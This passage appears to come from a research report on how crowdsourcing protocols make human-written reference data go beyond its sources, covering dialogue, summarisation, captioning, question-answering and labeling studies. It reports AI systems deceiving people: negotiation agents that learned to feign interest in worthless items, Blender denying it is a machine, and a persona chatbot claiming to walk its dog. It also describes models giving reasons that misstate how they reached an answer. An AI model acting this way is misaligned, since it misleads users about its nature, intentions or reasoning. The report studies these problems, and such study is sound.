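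Dziri and colleagues then had four crowdworkers label 4,000 replies from Wizard of Wikipedia. The researchers chose this dataset because its sources are short, averaging 27 words, compared with 215 in CMU-DoG and 300 in Topical-Chat. The workers had passed a 14-question test and a trial round, and the researchers inspected their work daily. The workers marked 74.4% of the replies as unsupported, 12 percentage points more than the students did.

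The students' figure has a margin of error of about seven points, so which replies were sampled probably doesn't explain the whole gap. The crowdworkers may have been stricter, or worse at recognising a paraphrase. Their larger sample is less precise than it looks because only four people labeled it. If each labeled 1,000 replies, and differences between labelers accounted for 2% of the variance, the design effect would be about 21, and the 4,000 labels would be equivalent to about 190 independent ones. The safest estimate is that between three-fifths and three-quarters of the replies went beyond the source.

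### True but unsupported

A reply counted as unsupported if the evidence did not support it, even if it was true. Crowdworkers marked on a form whether the reply contained any unsupported information, and the form listed opinions and feelings as examples alongside facts. In one conversation that Dinan and colleagues reprint, the apprentice is a lifeguard and asks how the wizard knows so much about the job. The wizard replies that they have "just been around beaches" and are not "a super strong swimmer". These claims may well be accurate, but no encyclopedia could support them.

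The labelers also judged each reply against less text than the wizard had read. Wizards saw about 61 sentences at each turn but could mark only one as the basis for their reply, and the labelers checked the reply against the marked text, so a correct fact from another sentence on the screen could count as unsupported. On the other hand, the audit left out turns on which the wizard had clicked "no sentence used". Counting those 6.2% of turns as unsupported would raise the students' total only from 62.0% to 64.4%.

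About half of the unsupported replies in Wizard of Wikipedia were disclosures, so roughly a third of all replies went beyond the source by talking about the writer. Most of the other unsupported replies added facts, gave advice, asked about something unrelated or went along with a claim the partner had made. Nobody checked the added facts, so the audit gives no estimate of how many were false. It also doesn't separate additions from contradictions, so a wizard who misread the source and a wizard who added a correct date end up in the same category. The audit's categories build on *Evaluating Attribution in Dialogue Systems* (Dziri, Rashkin and colleagues, 2021), which studied models' replies. In a pilot for that work, the researchers tried to distinguish unsupported additions, contradictions of the source and off-topic statements, but found the boundaries too hard to define.

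A different test of the same dataset gives a much lower figure than the students' 62%. Raters in the study by Gros and colleagues judged that a machine couldn't truthfully give 14% of the wizards' replies. The same raters judged eight other sources of dialogue. They rejected about 30% of lines from a dataset in which workers took on personas and got to know each other, but almost none from MultiWOZ, in which the person replying handles tasks such as restaurant bookings. These figures are rough, because each source was judged on about a hundred lines and fewer than half of the survey responses passed the researchers' quality filters. Raters also seldom gave factual accuracy as a reason for their scores, so the 14% is a better guide to how often a model might copy an impossible claim about itself than to how often it might copy a factual error such as a wrong date.

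Neither test measures how often writers admitted ignorance when they should have. Dziri and colleagues put "I'm not sure about that" in the generic category, along with remarks like "Sounds good". Only about 5% of the Wizard of Wikipedia replies were generic, so wizards who had chosen a sentence very rarely sent a reply that only expressed doubt. Some replies combined doubt with a fact. The one about dragons in the table above, which begins "I'm not sure, but I know", was counted as supported.

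### How the wizards worked

Dinan and colleagues took about a thousand short personas from an earlier dataset, with lines such as "I recently got a cat", and had workers match each line to Wikipedia articles. This gave them topics such as Gouda cheese, bowling and Arnold Schwarzenegger. Each pair of workers saw two or three related topics, and one of them picked a topic and spoke first. When Gros and colleagues showed raters persona lines from that earlier dataset, the raters thought about half were lines a machine couldn't truthfully say.

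After each message from the apprentice, a search system fetched the first paragraphs of seven articles that matched the last two turns, along with the first ten sentences of the article on the original topic. The wizard could open any of these articles and click on one sentence before typing a reply. Each person had to take at least four or five turns.

Dinan and colleagues told wizards to be fun and engaging and not to parrot the text. The published account of the instructions contains no rule against adding other material, and the researchers observed that both partners offered "a mixture of facts and personal feelings". A wizard who mentioned a hobby was therefore doing the job as described, and the instructions are a more likely cause of such remarks than carelessness.

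The results for Wizard of Wikipedia fit this explanation. The largest group of replies (42.3%) mixed the chosen sentence with something else, as expected from people who had to use a text without repeating it. The apprentices also rarely asked for information, so much of the time the wizards just had to keep up a friendly conversation. By a rough count of question marks and question words, only 13.9% of the apprentices' messages contained a question, while 39.5% answered one from the wizard.

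However, the wording of these instructions can't fully explain the total, because the other two datasets have similar totals. CMU-DoG workers had to persuade a partner to watch a film or discuss a text about it, and Topical-Chat workers had to use their facts to chat knowledgeably. All three groups were making conversation, and Dziri and colleagues suspect that the workers had little incentive to stick to the source. That could matter more than a phrase such as "fun and engaging", but the researchers did not test it.

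The three datasets differ far more in how many replies ignored the source completely. In Wizard of Wikipedia, 19.7% did, compared with 61.4% in CMU-DoG. Making wizards click on a sentence before they typed may have kept them closer to it. But CMU-DoG also had much longer sources, a single subject and different rules about who could see the text, any of which could explain the gap.

A second audit of Wizard of Wikipedia suggests that a partner's questions may also lead writers away from the source. Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, sampled 200 replies that directly followed a question, hoping to avoid small talk. Their labelers judged only 15.6% fully supported by the source. In Dziri and colleagues' sample the figure was about 33%, including the uncooperative replies. Questions may contribute to the difference because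 the source can't always answer them. A passage about surfing, for example, doesn't answer "Do you surf?" The two audits used different labelers and definitions, so the comparison is only suggestive.

### Text that nobody wrote for the task

Some datasets reuse text that people wrote for another purpose. XSum, for example, pairs 226,711 BBC news articles with one-sentence summaries. Each summary is the sentence a journalist wrote to introduce the article, and the rest of the article serves as the source text.

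In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020), Maynez, Narayan and colleagues had three trained labelers mark unsupported words in 500 of these sentences. They counted a sentence only if all three had marked at least one word in common. Even under this cautious rule, 76.9% of the sentences counted. Of the 500, 73.1% added information that was not in the article, 7.4% misrepresented information that was, and a few did both. In one case the introduction places a London mayoral election in 2016, a year the article never gives. The journalist wrote the introduction and the article to be read together and had no need to repeat the year, which became unsupported when the dataset's creators separated the two.

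Maynez and colleagues presumed that the journalists' sentences were true without checking them. They did check summaries from models trained on XSum, and found that more than 90% of the best model's unsupported content was false. That model is long obsolete, and some of its errors came from misinterpreting the article. Still, a model that learns from journalists to add years that aren't in the article needs another source for them.

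WikiBio, which matches tables of facts from Wikipedia with sentences from the corresponding biographies, has a similar problem. In one example, the sentence describes Michael Dahlquist as a drummer in the Seattle band Silkworm, but the table gives only his occupation, instrument and birthplace. Dhingra, Faruqui and colleagues (2019), in *Handling Divergent Reference Texts when Evaluating Table-to-Text Generation*, showed each table and sentence to three crowdworkers. By majority vote, 62% of the sentences went beyond the table.

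This 62% is much less certain than the students' 62% for Wizard of Wikipedia, because agreement among the workers was low (kappa = 0.30). If they used "supported" and "unsupported" in about the same proportions as the final labels, any two of them agreed on only about two-thirds of the sentences. Dhingra and colleagues found that the workers sometimes disagreed about what a reader can reasonably infer from a table, such as whether someone born in Seattle whose table lists drums is a "Seattle drummer".

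Dhingra and colleagues expected fewer additions in WebNLG, a dataset for which people were asked to describe given facts. They found that WebNLG's descriptions covered more of the supplied facts than WikiBio's sentences did. But a description can include every supplied fact and still add others, and they didn't have workers label the additions.

### Photographs described on request

People also add unsupported details when they write specifically for a dataset. Flickr30K contains more than 30,000 photographs, each with five descriptions by crowdworkers. Researchers who built an earlier part of the collection believed that workers who saw only the picture would describe only what was in it. *Stereotyping and Bias in the Flickr30K Dataset* (van Miltenburg, 2016) disputes this with a photograph of a blond woman and a bald man with his arms crossed, who are looking at each other. One worker wrote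 roughly that. The other four described the pair as colleagues or as a boss and an employee, and one of them wrote that the woman was "being scolded by her boss in a stern lecture".

Van Miltenburg grouped such guesses into six kinds: what people were doing, their ethnicity, what event they were attending, why they were doing something, how they were related and what job they had. Workers often took adults near children for parents, and one called a man in a workshop a graphic designer. Van Miltenburg found these examples by browsing the pictures for patterns, so the study shows what kinds of guesses occur but not how common they are.

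The same kinds of guesses turned up in other languages. In *Cross-linguistic differences and similarities in image descriptions*, van Miltenburg, Elliott and Vossen (2017) collected about 10,000 Dutch descriptions of Flickr30K pictures and compared some of them with English and German ones. Workers in all three languages decided that an older woman in one picture was a grandmother. Another picture showed the Tuileries Garden in Paris. Three Dutch workers recognised the place or its surroundings, and one named the garden correctly, but an American worker thought the picture showed the Washington Monument. A model trained on these descriptions would learn to name places from both the correct description and the mistaken one.

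For the Dutch collection, workers had to describe each picture "in one complete, but simple sentence", after studying sample descriptions that ranged from very good to very bad. They earned five cents per picture and had to spend at least 90 seconds on every five pictures. Van Miltenburg and colleagues suggest that workers look for specific details because they fear a reviewer will reject a description that is too general. That would encourage guessing. A worker might write "a mother with her baby" because it sounds better informed than the safer "a woman with a baby". The quality checks seem to have done little to discourage this, since the researchers don't list speculation among their reasons for removing 60 workers. They removed most of them for ungrammatical sentences and the rest for filler text, random characters, the wrong language or other poor work.

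### One test for four datasets

Comparing percentages from different audits is risky because each audit had its own rule. Maynez and colleagues needed three labelers to agree on a word, Dhingra and colleagues took a majority vote on a whole sentence, and Dziri and colleagues counted feelings as well as facts. Rashkin and colleagues offer a fairer comparison because they had one team of nine full-time labelers apply the same test to 200 references from each of four datasets. Five labelers judged each reference. They first decided whether they could understand it without the source, then read the source and decided whether adding "according to the source" to the front of the reference would be accurate.

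| Dataset | Reference | Fully supported |
|---|---|---|
| Wizard of Wikipedia | A wizard's reply to a message containing a question | 15.6% |
| CNN/Daily Mail | Bullet-point highlights that journalists published with a news article | 54.1% |
| QReCC | An answer in a conversation built around factual questions | 87.8% |
| ToTTo | A sentence describing selected cells of a table | 91.0% |

The percentages exclude references that the labelers couldn't interpret, which made up 14% of the news highlights and 16% of the table descriptions. One unsupported detail was enough to fail a whole reference, so longer texts had more chances to fail.

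Even allowing for this, collecting text specially for a task doesn't guarantee that the text is faithful. The wizards wrote for a dataset and did far worse than journalists writing for newspaper readers. The kind of task may matter more. References that answer a factual question or describe a table were mostly supported, whereas the wizards, who were trying to be enjoyable to talk to, mostly went beyond the source. A developer who wants a model to stick to its sources would have reason to prefer question answering and table description. But those tasks would produce few examples of how to handle small talk truthfully, which a chatbot also needs.

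### Recent data

Researchers still use some of these old datasets. *A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models* (2025) lists XSum and CNN/Daily Mail among the most common datasets for evaluating summaries. There seems to be no comparable public audit from 2025 or 2026 of the general-purpose demonstrations that people write for today's assistants. The rates in older conversations can't substitute for one, because answering a request for tax advice is a different task from chatting about cheese as a wizard.

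The closest recent work covers other kinds of text. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) reports annotation errors in about 42.5% of the validation items in FOLIO, a dataset for testing how well models turn English into formal logic. Across FOLIO and a second dataset, leading models scored 11 to 23 percentage points higher after the researchers corrected the answers. Errors therefore remain common in at least some reference answers that researchers rely on. However, developers use these items to test models, and logic formulas contain no personal details, such as hobbies, or expressions of uncertainty.

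*An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (2026) observes that little research directly addresses the factual errors people make in writing. The researchers classified errors from published corrections. Because they lacked suitable datasets of real errors, they simulated similar ones to test whether models could spot them.

*Fine-Tuning a 7B Advisor on Free-Tier GPUs* (2025) reports that an AI judge found a clear factual error in 11 of 40 synthetic training answers, or 27.5%. With so few answers, the true rate could plausibly be between 16% and 43%, and no person checked the judge's verdicts. Without a matching audit of human-written answers, the result doesn't show whether people or models make more mistakes.

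### From a rate to a cause

An audit can measure how common a fault is and sort it into types, but it can't show which part of the protocol caused it. For example, there are at least three possible reasons why workers called the older woman in the photograph a grandmother. They may have feared that their work would be rejected if they wrote only "an older woman". They may have had no idea who would read the description and imagined someone who wanted a story. Or people may see any older woman with a baby as a grandmother, whatever a researcher tells them.

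Van Miltenburg and colleagues couldn't choose between these because they had copied the English and German task as closely as possible so that they could compare languages. As a result, all three groups worked under much the same conditions. They list task design and the audience that workers have in mind among the likely influences on a description, and note that studying either would require changing the experiment. A researcher could, for instance, randomly assign half the workers to a version that promises to accept plain descriptions, then compare how often each half mentions grandmothers.

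## Datasets that gave their writers different roles and information

Researchers have seldom assigned writers to different protocols at random, but teams have used different protocols to build similar datasets. Comparing those datasets gives a rough idea of how a role, a goal or a piece of information affects what people write. The datasets usually differ in several ways, so other explanations for differences in the writing are nearly always possible.

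### Questions that the text doesn't answer

A model can learn to decline questions by imitation only if some reference answers decline one. Several datasets contain questions that workers asked about a text, with answers taken from that text. The number of questions the text didn't answer depended heavily on what the askers could see and on their instructions.

In *CoQA* (Reddy, Chen and Manning, 2018), both partners in a conversation could read the same passage, and only 1.3% of the questions had no answer in the passage. In *QuAC* (Choi, He and colleagues, 2018), the "student" asking questions saw only the heading of a Wikipedia section and the article's opening paragraph, while a "teacher" could read the whole section, and 20.2% of the questions had no answer.

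Changing the instructions given to workers changed the kind of questions they wrote for SQuAD. *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) gave workers a paragraph and asked for up to five questions, each with its answer highlighted in the text, so nobody could submit a question without one. *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) used the same articles but asked for questions that the paragraph seemed to answer but did not. One paragraph mentions an unnamed 1937 treaty on whaling and the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. A worker asked for the name of the treaty, with the eagle act as a plausible wrong answer.

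| Dataset | What the asker saw | Rule on unanswerable questions | Share unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 1.1 | The whole paragraph | Not allowed | None intended, though later workers disputed 2.6% |
| CoQA | The whole passage | Allowed | 1.3% |
| NewsQA | A summary of the article | Allowed, but removed afterwards | 9.5% |
| QuAC | A heading and an introduction | Allowed, but the third ended the conversation | 20.2% |
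| SQuAD 2.0 | The whole paragraph | Requested | 33% in training, about 50% in testing |

The two rounds of SQuAD are the most closely matched pair in the table. They used the same articles and crowdwork platform and paid $9 and $10.50 an hour, although the second group had more time per paragraph and saw the earlier questions for inspiration. The percentages for SQuAD 2.0 only reflect how many old and new questions its builders chose to mix, so they don't measure how often people naturally ask something that a text can't answer.

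QuAC and CoQA come closer to measuring that. *Learn to Resolve Conversational Dependency*, a 2021 paper that compares the two, attributes the gap to who could see the text. This makes sense because someone who has just read a passage rarely asks about something it leaves out, while someone who has read only the heading can't know what it leaves out. NewsQA, whose askers saw a summary, falls in between. However, QuAC's articles are mostly about people, while CoQA's passages range from children's stories to science. About half of QuAC's questions are also open-ended, such as what somebody's childhood was like, while most of CoQA's can be answered with a name or a short phrase. Hiding the text may have caused some of that difference too, since it is hard to ask for a detail without knowing it exists.

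QuAC's rules probably lowered its share of "no answer" replies. A conversation ended after the third such reply, which cut short the conversations with the most unanswerable questions. In one about the invasion of Ireland in 1169, the student asked whether invasions were common, who led this one and whether England defeated the Irish armies, and the section answered none of these. Choi and colleagues also paid for each completed turn, at a rate that rose as the conversation went on, so a third "no answer" cost both partners money. Survey respondents learn to say "no" when a "yes" brings more questions, and QuAC's teachers had a similar reason to choose a vaguely relevant excerpt instead of "no answer". Four other workers later answered each test question without having to keep a conversation going. Comparing how often they and the original teachers chose "no answer" would show whether the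 teachers responded to this incentive.

The kind of unanswerable question matters as well as the number. Yatskar (2018), in *A Qualitative Comparison of CoQA, SQuAD 2.0 and QuAC*, sorted the unanswerable questions about 50 texts from each dataset. In QuAC, 71% were about something the text could plausibly have included. In SQuAD 2.0, only 16% were, while 43% had a false premise or mixed up names so that the question made no sense. The CoQA texts had only five supposedly unanswerable questions, two of which had answers. Training on QuAC therefore gives a model practice at noticing gaps in a text, which is probably closer to what a user's honest question would require than practice with the trick questions in SQuAD 2.0.

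In 2018, a model trained on SQuAD 2.0 scored 34.3 out of 100 on QuAC, while the same type of model trained on QuAC scored 60.6. Much larger models have since replaced this type. The gap also doesn't measure how well the habit of declining to answer transferred, because QuAC's answers are about five times as long as SQuAD's and depend on earlier turns in the conversation.

Hiding a text from the asker doesn't by itself make the answers honest. In both QuAC and *Wizard of Wikipedia*, the askers couldn't see the text, so they asked some questions it didn't cover. A QuAC teacher could only copy an excerpt or choose "no answer", and the student saw that choice. A wizard could type anything, and most of the wizards' replies went beyond the text. The answer options may explain why teachers reported that the text had no answer while wizards supplied their own, although the wizards were also told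 to be fun.

### Different information within one dataset

Two other datasets each contain more than one arrangement of information, so comparing arrangements within a dataset avoids some of the differences between research teams. *A Dataset for Document Grounded Conversations* (Zhou, Prabhumoye and Black, 2018) describes CMU-DoG, a set of 4,112 conversations about 30 films. In 2,128 of them, only one of the two workers could read about the film. That worker had to persuade the other to watch or avoid it, and the other was told to "pretend you are interested". In the remaining 1,984, both workers could read the text and were told to imagine that they had just watched the film and to show whether they liked it.

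Every worker who had the text was also told not to use personal knowledge that it didn't contain, but about two-thirds of the replies that Dziri and colleagues audited went beyond the text. The instructions made this hard to avoid, because workers had to imagine they had seen the film, and reacting to it meant saying things that aren't in an encyclopedia. Dziri and colleagues gave a single figure for both conditions, so it isn't clear which produced more unsupported replies.

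Zhou and colleagues print an example of each. In the first, the worker with the text admits not having seen *Inception* and tells the partner three times that something isn't in the text, such as the film's length. This worker also gives the release year as 2009, as the text does, but the film came out in 2010. In the second, where both workers had the text, they talk like fans of *The Shape of Water*, and one calls Guillermo del Toro a favourite director.

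These are only two conversations, and the conditions differed in the task as well as in who could read the text. The published counts of words taken from the text do not show which condition kept closer to it, because Zhou and colleagues counted them per message in one condition and per group of messages in the other. However, they asked workers who had the text whether they had seen the film before. Matching those replies to the conversations would show how many of the fond memories came from people who had never watched it.

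*Topical-Chat* (Gopalakrishnan, Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2023) is closer to a real experiment because it assigned each conversation at random to one of four arrangements. It gave the partners no fixed roles. In two arrangements both partners had the same reading material. In a third they had different fun facts, and in the fourth one partner had longer encyclopedia extracts. Messages in the training conversations averaged 19.6 or 19.7 words in all four, so the arrangement had no visible effect on how much people wrote. Auditing a sample from each arrangement would show whether people add more unsupported claims when their partner has read something different. The cleanest test would take partners who had the same news article and extracts, and compare those who had the same fun facts with those who had different ones.

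Topical-Chat's workers also had to record the source of each message, and they could choose "personal knowledge". CMU-DoG banned the use of personal knowledge, yet the two datasets' overall rates of unsupported replies were less than three percentage points apart. The datasets differ in subject and reading material, so the comparison isn't conclusive, but it suggests that a ban achieves little when the rest of the task calls for lively conversation.

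### Invented lives

PersonaChat assigned each writer a character to play. In *Personalizing Dialogue Agents*, Zhang, Dinan and colleagues (2018) had workers invent 1,155 characters, each described in at least five short sentences, such as "I am an artist" and "I have four children". Other workers then played these characters in 10,907 conversations, with instructions to get to know each other and a bonus for high-quality chats. The researchers wanted chatbots that had more consistent personalities than existing ones and gave fewer vague answers, such as "I don't know".

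The workers often had to improvise. The one playing the artist told a partner that the children were between 10 and 21 years old and that the family was about to watch *Game of Thrones*. The character description mentioned the children and a love of the show, but not the children's ages or the plan to watch it. These invented details weren't lies, because both workers knew they were playing parts.

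A model trained on such a line can learn to keep to a given character description only if the prompt includes that description. Otherwise, the model can lower its loss only by making children, jobs and pets more likely in general. Zhang and colleagues trained models with and without the description. Even when the prompt includes it, a reference answer that adds the children's ages teaches the model to embellish.

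Raters in Gros and colleagues' 2022 study judged about half of the individual character lines unsuitable for a machine. If lines were independent, only 3% of five-line characters would be suitable in full. In conversations, rejection rates varied with the writers' roles. Raters rejected about 10% of lines from people who were listening sympathetically or asking for a donation, a third of the rate for people getting acquainted in character. The topics also differed, so the roles may not explain the whole difference.

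In *The R-U-A-Robot Dataset*, Gros, Li and Yu (2021) asked chatbots whether they were machines, using 100 different wordings. Blender, a research chatbot trained on data that included conversations like PersonaChat's, denied being a machine 70 times and admitted it 8 times. When the researchers added to its character description that it was a chatbot, denials fell to 28 and clear or partial admissions rose to 43. In another 25 replies it contradicted itself, for example by claiming to be human and then calling itself a chatbot.

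Gros and colleagues suspect that Blender learned to deny being a robot from real people who did so. But Blender's standard settings also gave it two random characters at the start of each conversation, and these could have prompted the denials. Training a version without the character data would help to separate the two explanations. Gros and colleagues also tested Amazon Alexa and Google Assistant in January 2021, and the two denied being machines only twice in total. Google Assistant clearly confirmed that it was a machine in 34 of its 100 replies, while Alexa did so in only two and mostly failed to handle the question.

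Users didn't seem to want chatbots to pretend to be human. When 96 people rated possible replies out of 7, "I am a chatbot" averaged 5.8 for trustworthiness and "I am human" averaged 2.3. The honest reply also scored higher for friendliness (4.7 against 3.1). The raters could see that the speaker was a chatbot, so these scores don't measure how they would have felt about a lie they didn't notice.

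Some developers later rewarded chatbots for staying in character. *Building Persona Consistent Dialogue Agents with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) includes a conversation in which a chatbot whose character description mentions a big dog tells a human that it is "just walking my dog". The claim fits the character but is false of the program, so rewarding consistency can make this kind of falsehood more common.

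### Rewards for winning

Bargaining gives writers a reason to mislead each other. In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) paid workers 15 cents a conversation to agree on how to divide some books, hats and balls. Each worker had private point values for the items and earned another 5 cents for a maximum score, but the values never allowed both partners to reach it. A worker with no use for the hats could pretend to want them, then give them up in return for the balls.

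Lewis and colleagues nevertheless describe the workers as generally honest. Their dataset records what every item was worth to each person, so others can check this by comparing a claim such as "the hats are no use to me" with the speaker's actual values, which isn't possible with a claim about surfing. Offers are harder to judge. An opening bid such as "I'd like the hats" may mislead a partner, but it isn't clearly false.

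A model trained only to imitate these 5,808 conversations gave in too easily. Against people it averaged 4.7 points out of 10, while its opponents averaged 5.8. Lewis and colleagues improved it in two ways. With reinforcement learning, the model bargained against a fixed copy of the imitating model and learned to favour messages that led to more points. With planning, it generated ten possible messages, simulated five endings for each and sent the message with the highest expected score. In the resulting conversations, the researchers found cases of agents feigning interest in worthless items. They concluded that the agents had "learnt to deceive" simply by pursuing their goals.

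The pursuit of points probably made deception more common, since the imitation-trained model gave deceptive messages a low probability. But the planner chose from messages this model generated, so it could send a bluff only if the model could already write one. Suppose that 1% of the model's messages are bluffs. At least one of ten candidates will then be a bluff about 10% of the time (1 − 0.99¹⁰), and the planner will choose it whenever it is expected to earn the most points. Behavior that is rare in the demonstrations can therefore become much more common once a developer selects for results.

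With both improvements, the agent scored 8.3 points to the imitating model's 4.2. It reached deals with people less often, only 57% of the time, and averaged 4.6 points against them, no better than the imitating model did.

The pattern was similar in CraigslistBargain, a set of 6,682 conversations in which workers haggled over goods from online advertisements. *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues*, the 2018 paper that introduced the dataset, shows that a bot trained to imitate these conversations "easily agrees". It proposes training the bargaining strategy separately from the wording. The dataset poses another risk to truthfulness because the sellers didn't own what they were selling. If a buyer asked whether a bike had any scratches and the advertisement didn't say, the seller had to admit ignorance or make something up.

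*Persuasion for Good* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2019) recorded 1,017 conversations in which one worker tried to persuade another to donate to a particular charity. Raters mostly thought a machine could truthfully say the persuaders' lines, but that doesn't mean the lines were true. A false claim about how the charity spends its money would pass the raters' test, because a machine could truthfully say it if it were correct. Finding out whether the goal led persuaders to mislead people would require checking their claims against the charity's records and their own donations.

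None of this shows that rewarding writers for winning makes them put many lies into a dataset. The clearest deception came from agents that developers had optimised for points, and those agents were tiny by today's standards. In Ren and colleagues' 2025 tests, much larger models contradicted their own beliefs, but those models had been through both imitation and reward training, so the tests don't show which of the two was responsible.

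### Reasons for someone else's answer

Some protocols give writers a conclusion and have them supply the reasons. The best-known example is e-SNLI, in which workers saw two sentences and a label indicating whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. They then wrote an explanation of the label. Sarah Wiegreffe and Ana Marasović reviewed e-SNLI and similar datasets in 2021.

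Suppose the sentences are "A man plays guitar on a stage" and "A musician performs for a crowd", and the second is labeled as not following from the first. A worker who would have said that it does follow now looks for an objection and writes that the man may be rehearsing in an empty hall. This is a good reason for the label, but the worker didn't use it to choose the label, and whoever did choose it may have been thinking of something else or clicked the wrong button.

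The worker was not dishonest, since the task was to defend the label. But if a model imitates the explanation and tells a user that it chose an answer *because* the hall might be empty, it may be giving a false account of how it reached the answer, even if the reason supports that answer.

Making the model write its reason first doesn't fully solve this. The workers' explanations depended on the label, so the probability of a label and a reason appearing together is

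p(label | sentences) × p(reason | sentences, label)

A model that writes the reason first learns the same combined probability in a different order:

p(reason | sentences) × p(label | sentences, reason)

A model that imitated the writers perfectly would produce the same pairs of labels and reasons either way. Once it has written that the hall may be empty, the label is almost determined, and the reason reads like an argument that led to that label.

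Wrong labels make matters worse, because a conscientious worker will try to justify them. *Do Answers to Boolean Questions Need Explanations?* (2021) gives an idea of how often this could happen. Its annotators received questions already labeled "yes" or "no" but could mark them as unanswerable, which they did for 9% of the questions from one dataset and 13% from another. One question was whether American Nintendo 64 games work in Australia, but the passage never mentioned Australia. If the annotators had been required to support the given answer, they would have had to present irrelevant text as evidence. Some of these questions had been paired with the wrong passage, so the rate could be quite different in other datasets.

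The labelers in Chew and colleagues' study explained labels they had chosen themselves, and could later change their minds. Such explanations are more likely to describe how the person decided, although people can be wrong about their own reasons. A developer could compare the two protocols by giving half the writers labels to explain and letting the other half choose their own. Giving the first group a few deliberately wrong labels would show how readily they defend answers they would not have chosen.

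## Experiments on instructions, answer options and pay

Comparisons between finished datasets leave too many possible explanations for their differences, so some researchers have randomly assigned workers to different versions of the same task. Their experiments on layout, suggested answers and bonuses tested labelers, who pick answers from a list. Most of the experiments with written answers come from research on workers who secretly use an AI model to write for them.

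### One task, five layouts

In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) paid 917 American labelers to judge, across 3,000 tweets, whether each tweet contained hate speech and whether it contained offensive language. The labelers all read the same definitions and examples, but the researchers randomly gave each person one of five screen layouts. Every tweet received three judgments in each layout.

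| Layout | Judged offensive | Judged hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| One screen per tweet, tick all that apply | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all again for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all again for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

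Labelers reported the least of both when they ticked boxes on a single screen. An empty box can mean "no" or "I didn't think about it", and survey respondents are known to skip options in such questions. Kern and colleagues suspect this layout is also the most common in practice, because it takes the fewest clicks.

They then trained BERT, a small and now obsolete language model from 2018, separately on the labels from each layout. They tested the five resulting models on 750 other tweets, using labels from all five layouts. Balanced accuracy, which averages a model's success rates on tweets with and without the feature, ranged from 77.2% to 80.2% for offensive language and from 68.1% to 70.4% for hate speech. The single-screen labels produced the worst model for offensive language. Its predictions agreed with those of the other four models at between 0.68 and 0.75, on a scale where 1 is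 perfect agreement, while those four agreed with each other at 0.86 or above.

This experiment is valuable because it measures how a change in protocol affects both the labels and the model trained on them. It can't show which layout led to a model that was right more often, since nobody had a correct set of labels to compare with. A model that scored three points higher was better at matching the labelers' answers, including any mistakes they shared.

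The direction of a layout effect is also hard to predict. Kern and colleagues summarise a 2022 experiment by Jacob Beck and others in which the single screen produced the most offensive-language labels, at 40.0%, compared with 35.4% on separate screens when hate speech came first and 33.8% when it came second. Layout mattered in both experiments, as survey research would suggest, but a developer could not have predicted either result from the other.

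For writers, the nearest equivalent of the single screen may be an empty text box, where they enter an answer without first being asked "Do you know this?" Asking that question first, on its own screen, would force writers to consider it, much as the separate screens did for offensive language. No one has tested whether they would then admit ignorance more often.

### "Don't know" buttons and sample answers

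In 2022, Beck and his co-authors also gave labelers a "don't know" option, and few used it. Beck reviewed research on labeling in his doctoral thesis, *Improving Annotation Quality* (2025), and concluded that the value of the option is still unclear.

The low usage probably has more to do with the task than with the button, since almost anyone can form a view on whether a tweet is offensive. People do decline when the question calls for it, as QuAC's teachers did. Writers of demonstrations may face requests for drug doses or court rulings that they know nothing about. If a fifth of the prompts were beyond a group of writers and they declined only 3% of all prompts, they must have guessed or looked things up for at least 17%. To tell guessing from research, a developer could include some questions that no source answers and see who answers them anyway.

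Sample answers may influence writers more than rules do. In 2023 Mihir Parmar and colleagues compared the examples in the instructions for 14 language datasets with what workers wrote, and found that the workers often reproduced patterns from the examples. These workers were mostly writing questions, and the researchers compared finished datasets rather than randomly varying the examples, so some of the resemblance may come from the task. But if writers treat sample answers the same way, guidelines that permit "I don't know" but show only confident answers will mostly produce confident answers.

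### Correcting a machine's answer

A protocol can also give people a machine's answer to correct. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested this with 2,784 paid labelers recruited through the research platform Prolific. Each labeler saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Above each table was a figure "according to the AI", and the labeler had to say whether it was correct. The researchers had chosen the figures, so they knew which were wrong.

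The researchers randomly varied three things. Half the labelers had to type in the right number whenever they flagged an error, while the rest only had to flag it. Half saw three correct suggestions at the start, and the other half saw three wrong ones. Half could win a £0.75 bonus, on top of a £1.95 fee, if they finished in the most accurate tenth. They then measured performance on the last seven tables, four of which had a wrong figure.

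Labelers who had to type a correction flagged fewer figures. They let more of the machine's errors through but also rejected fewer of its correct figures, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Their raw accuracy was slightly higher (68% against 66%), but the difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for the labelers' characteristics and the time they took.

This is the motivated misreporting known from surveys, but it doesn't always make the data less accurate. If a machine is nearly always right, discouraging corrections could help, because most corrections would be mistaken. The remaining errors would then be the machine's. Beck and colleagues cite earlier research in which errors were more systematic when people worked from suggestions than when they worked alone, and a model can learn systematic errors more easily than random ones.

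Labelers' success at catching errors depended heavily on the kind of error. They spotted 82% of figures with a wrong digit and about 77% of those taken from the wrong row or column, but only 31% of errors that required applying the rules for which emissions count. One correct figure looked wrong to anyone who didn't know that there are two ways to count emissions from purchased electricity. Only 21% of labelers accepted it, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. If writers edit drafts in the same way, they will fix a date that differs from the source on the screen but leave in a plausible, false explanation.

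The first three suggestions and the bonus made no clear difference. Labelers who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who liked it, but fewer than half of the sample had answered the attitude survey, and the researchers couldn't assign attitudes at random.

Everyone in this experiment saw suggestions, so it doesn't show whether people would have done better without them. *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021) offers some evidence that labelers don't simply accept whatever a model suggests. It found that they accepted about 70% of the suggestions and that this rate barely changed as they worked, and it concluded that they stayed critical. The stable rate rules out growing trust, but the labelers could have accepted too many suggestions throughout.

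### Paying people to be honest

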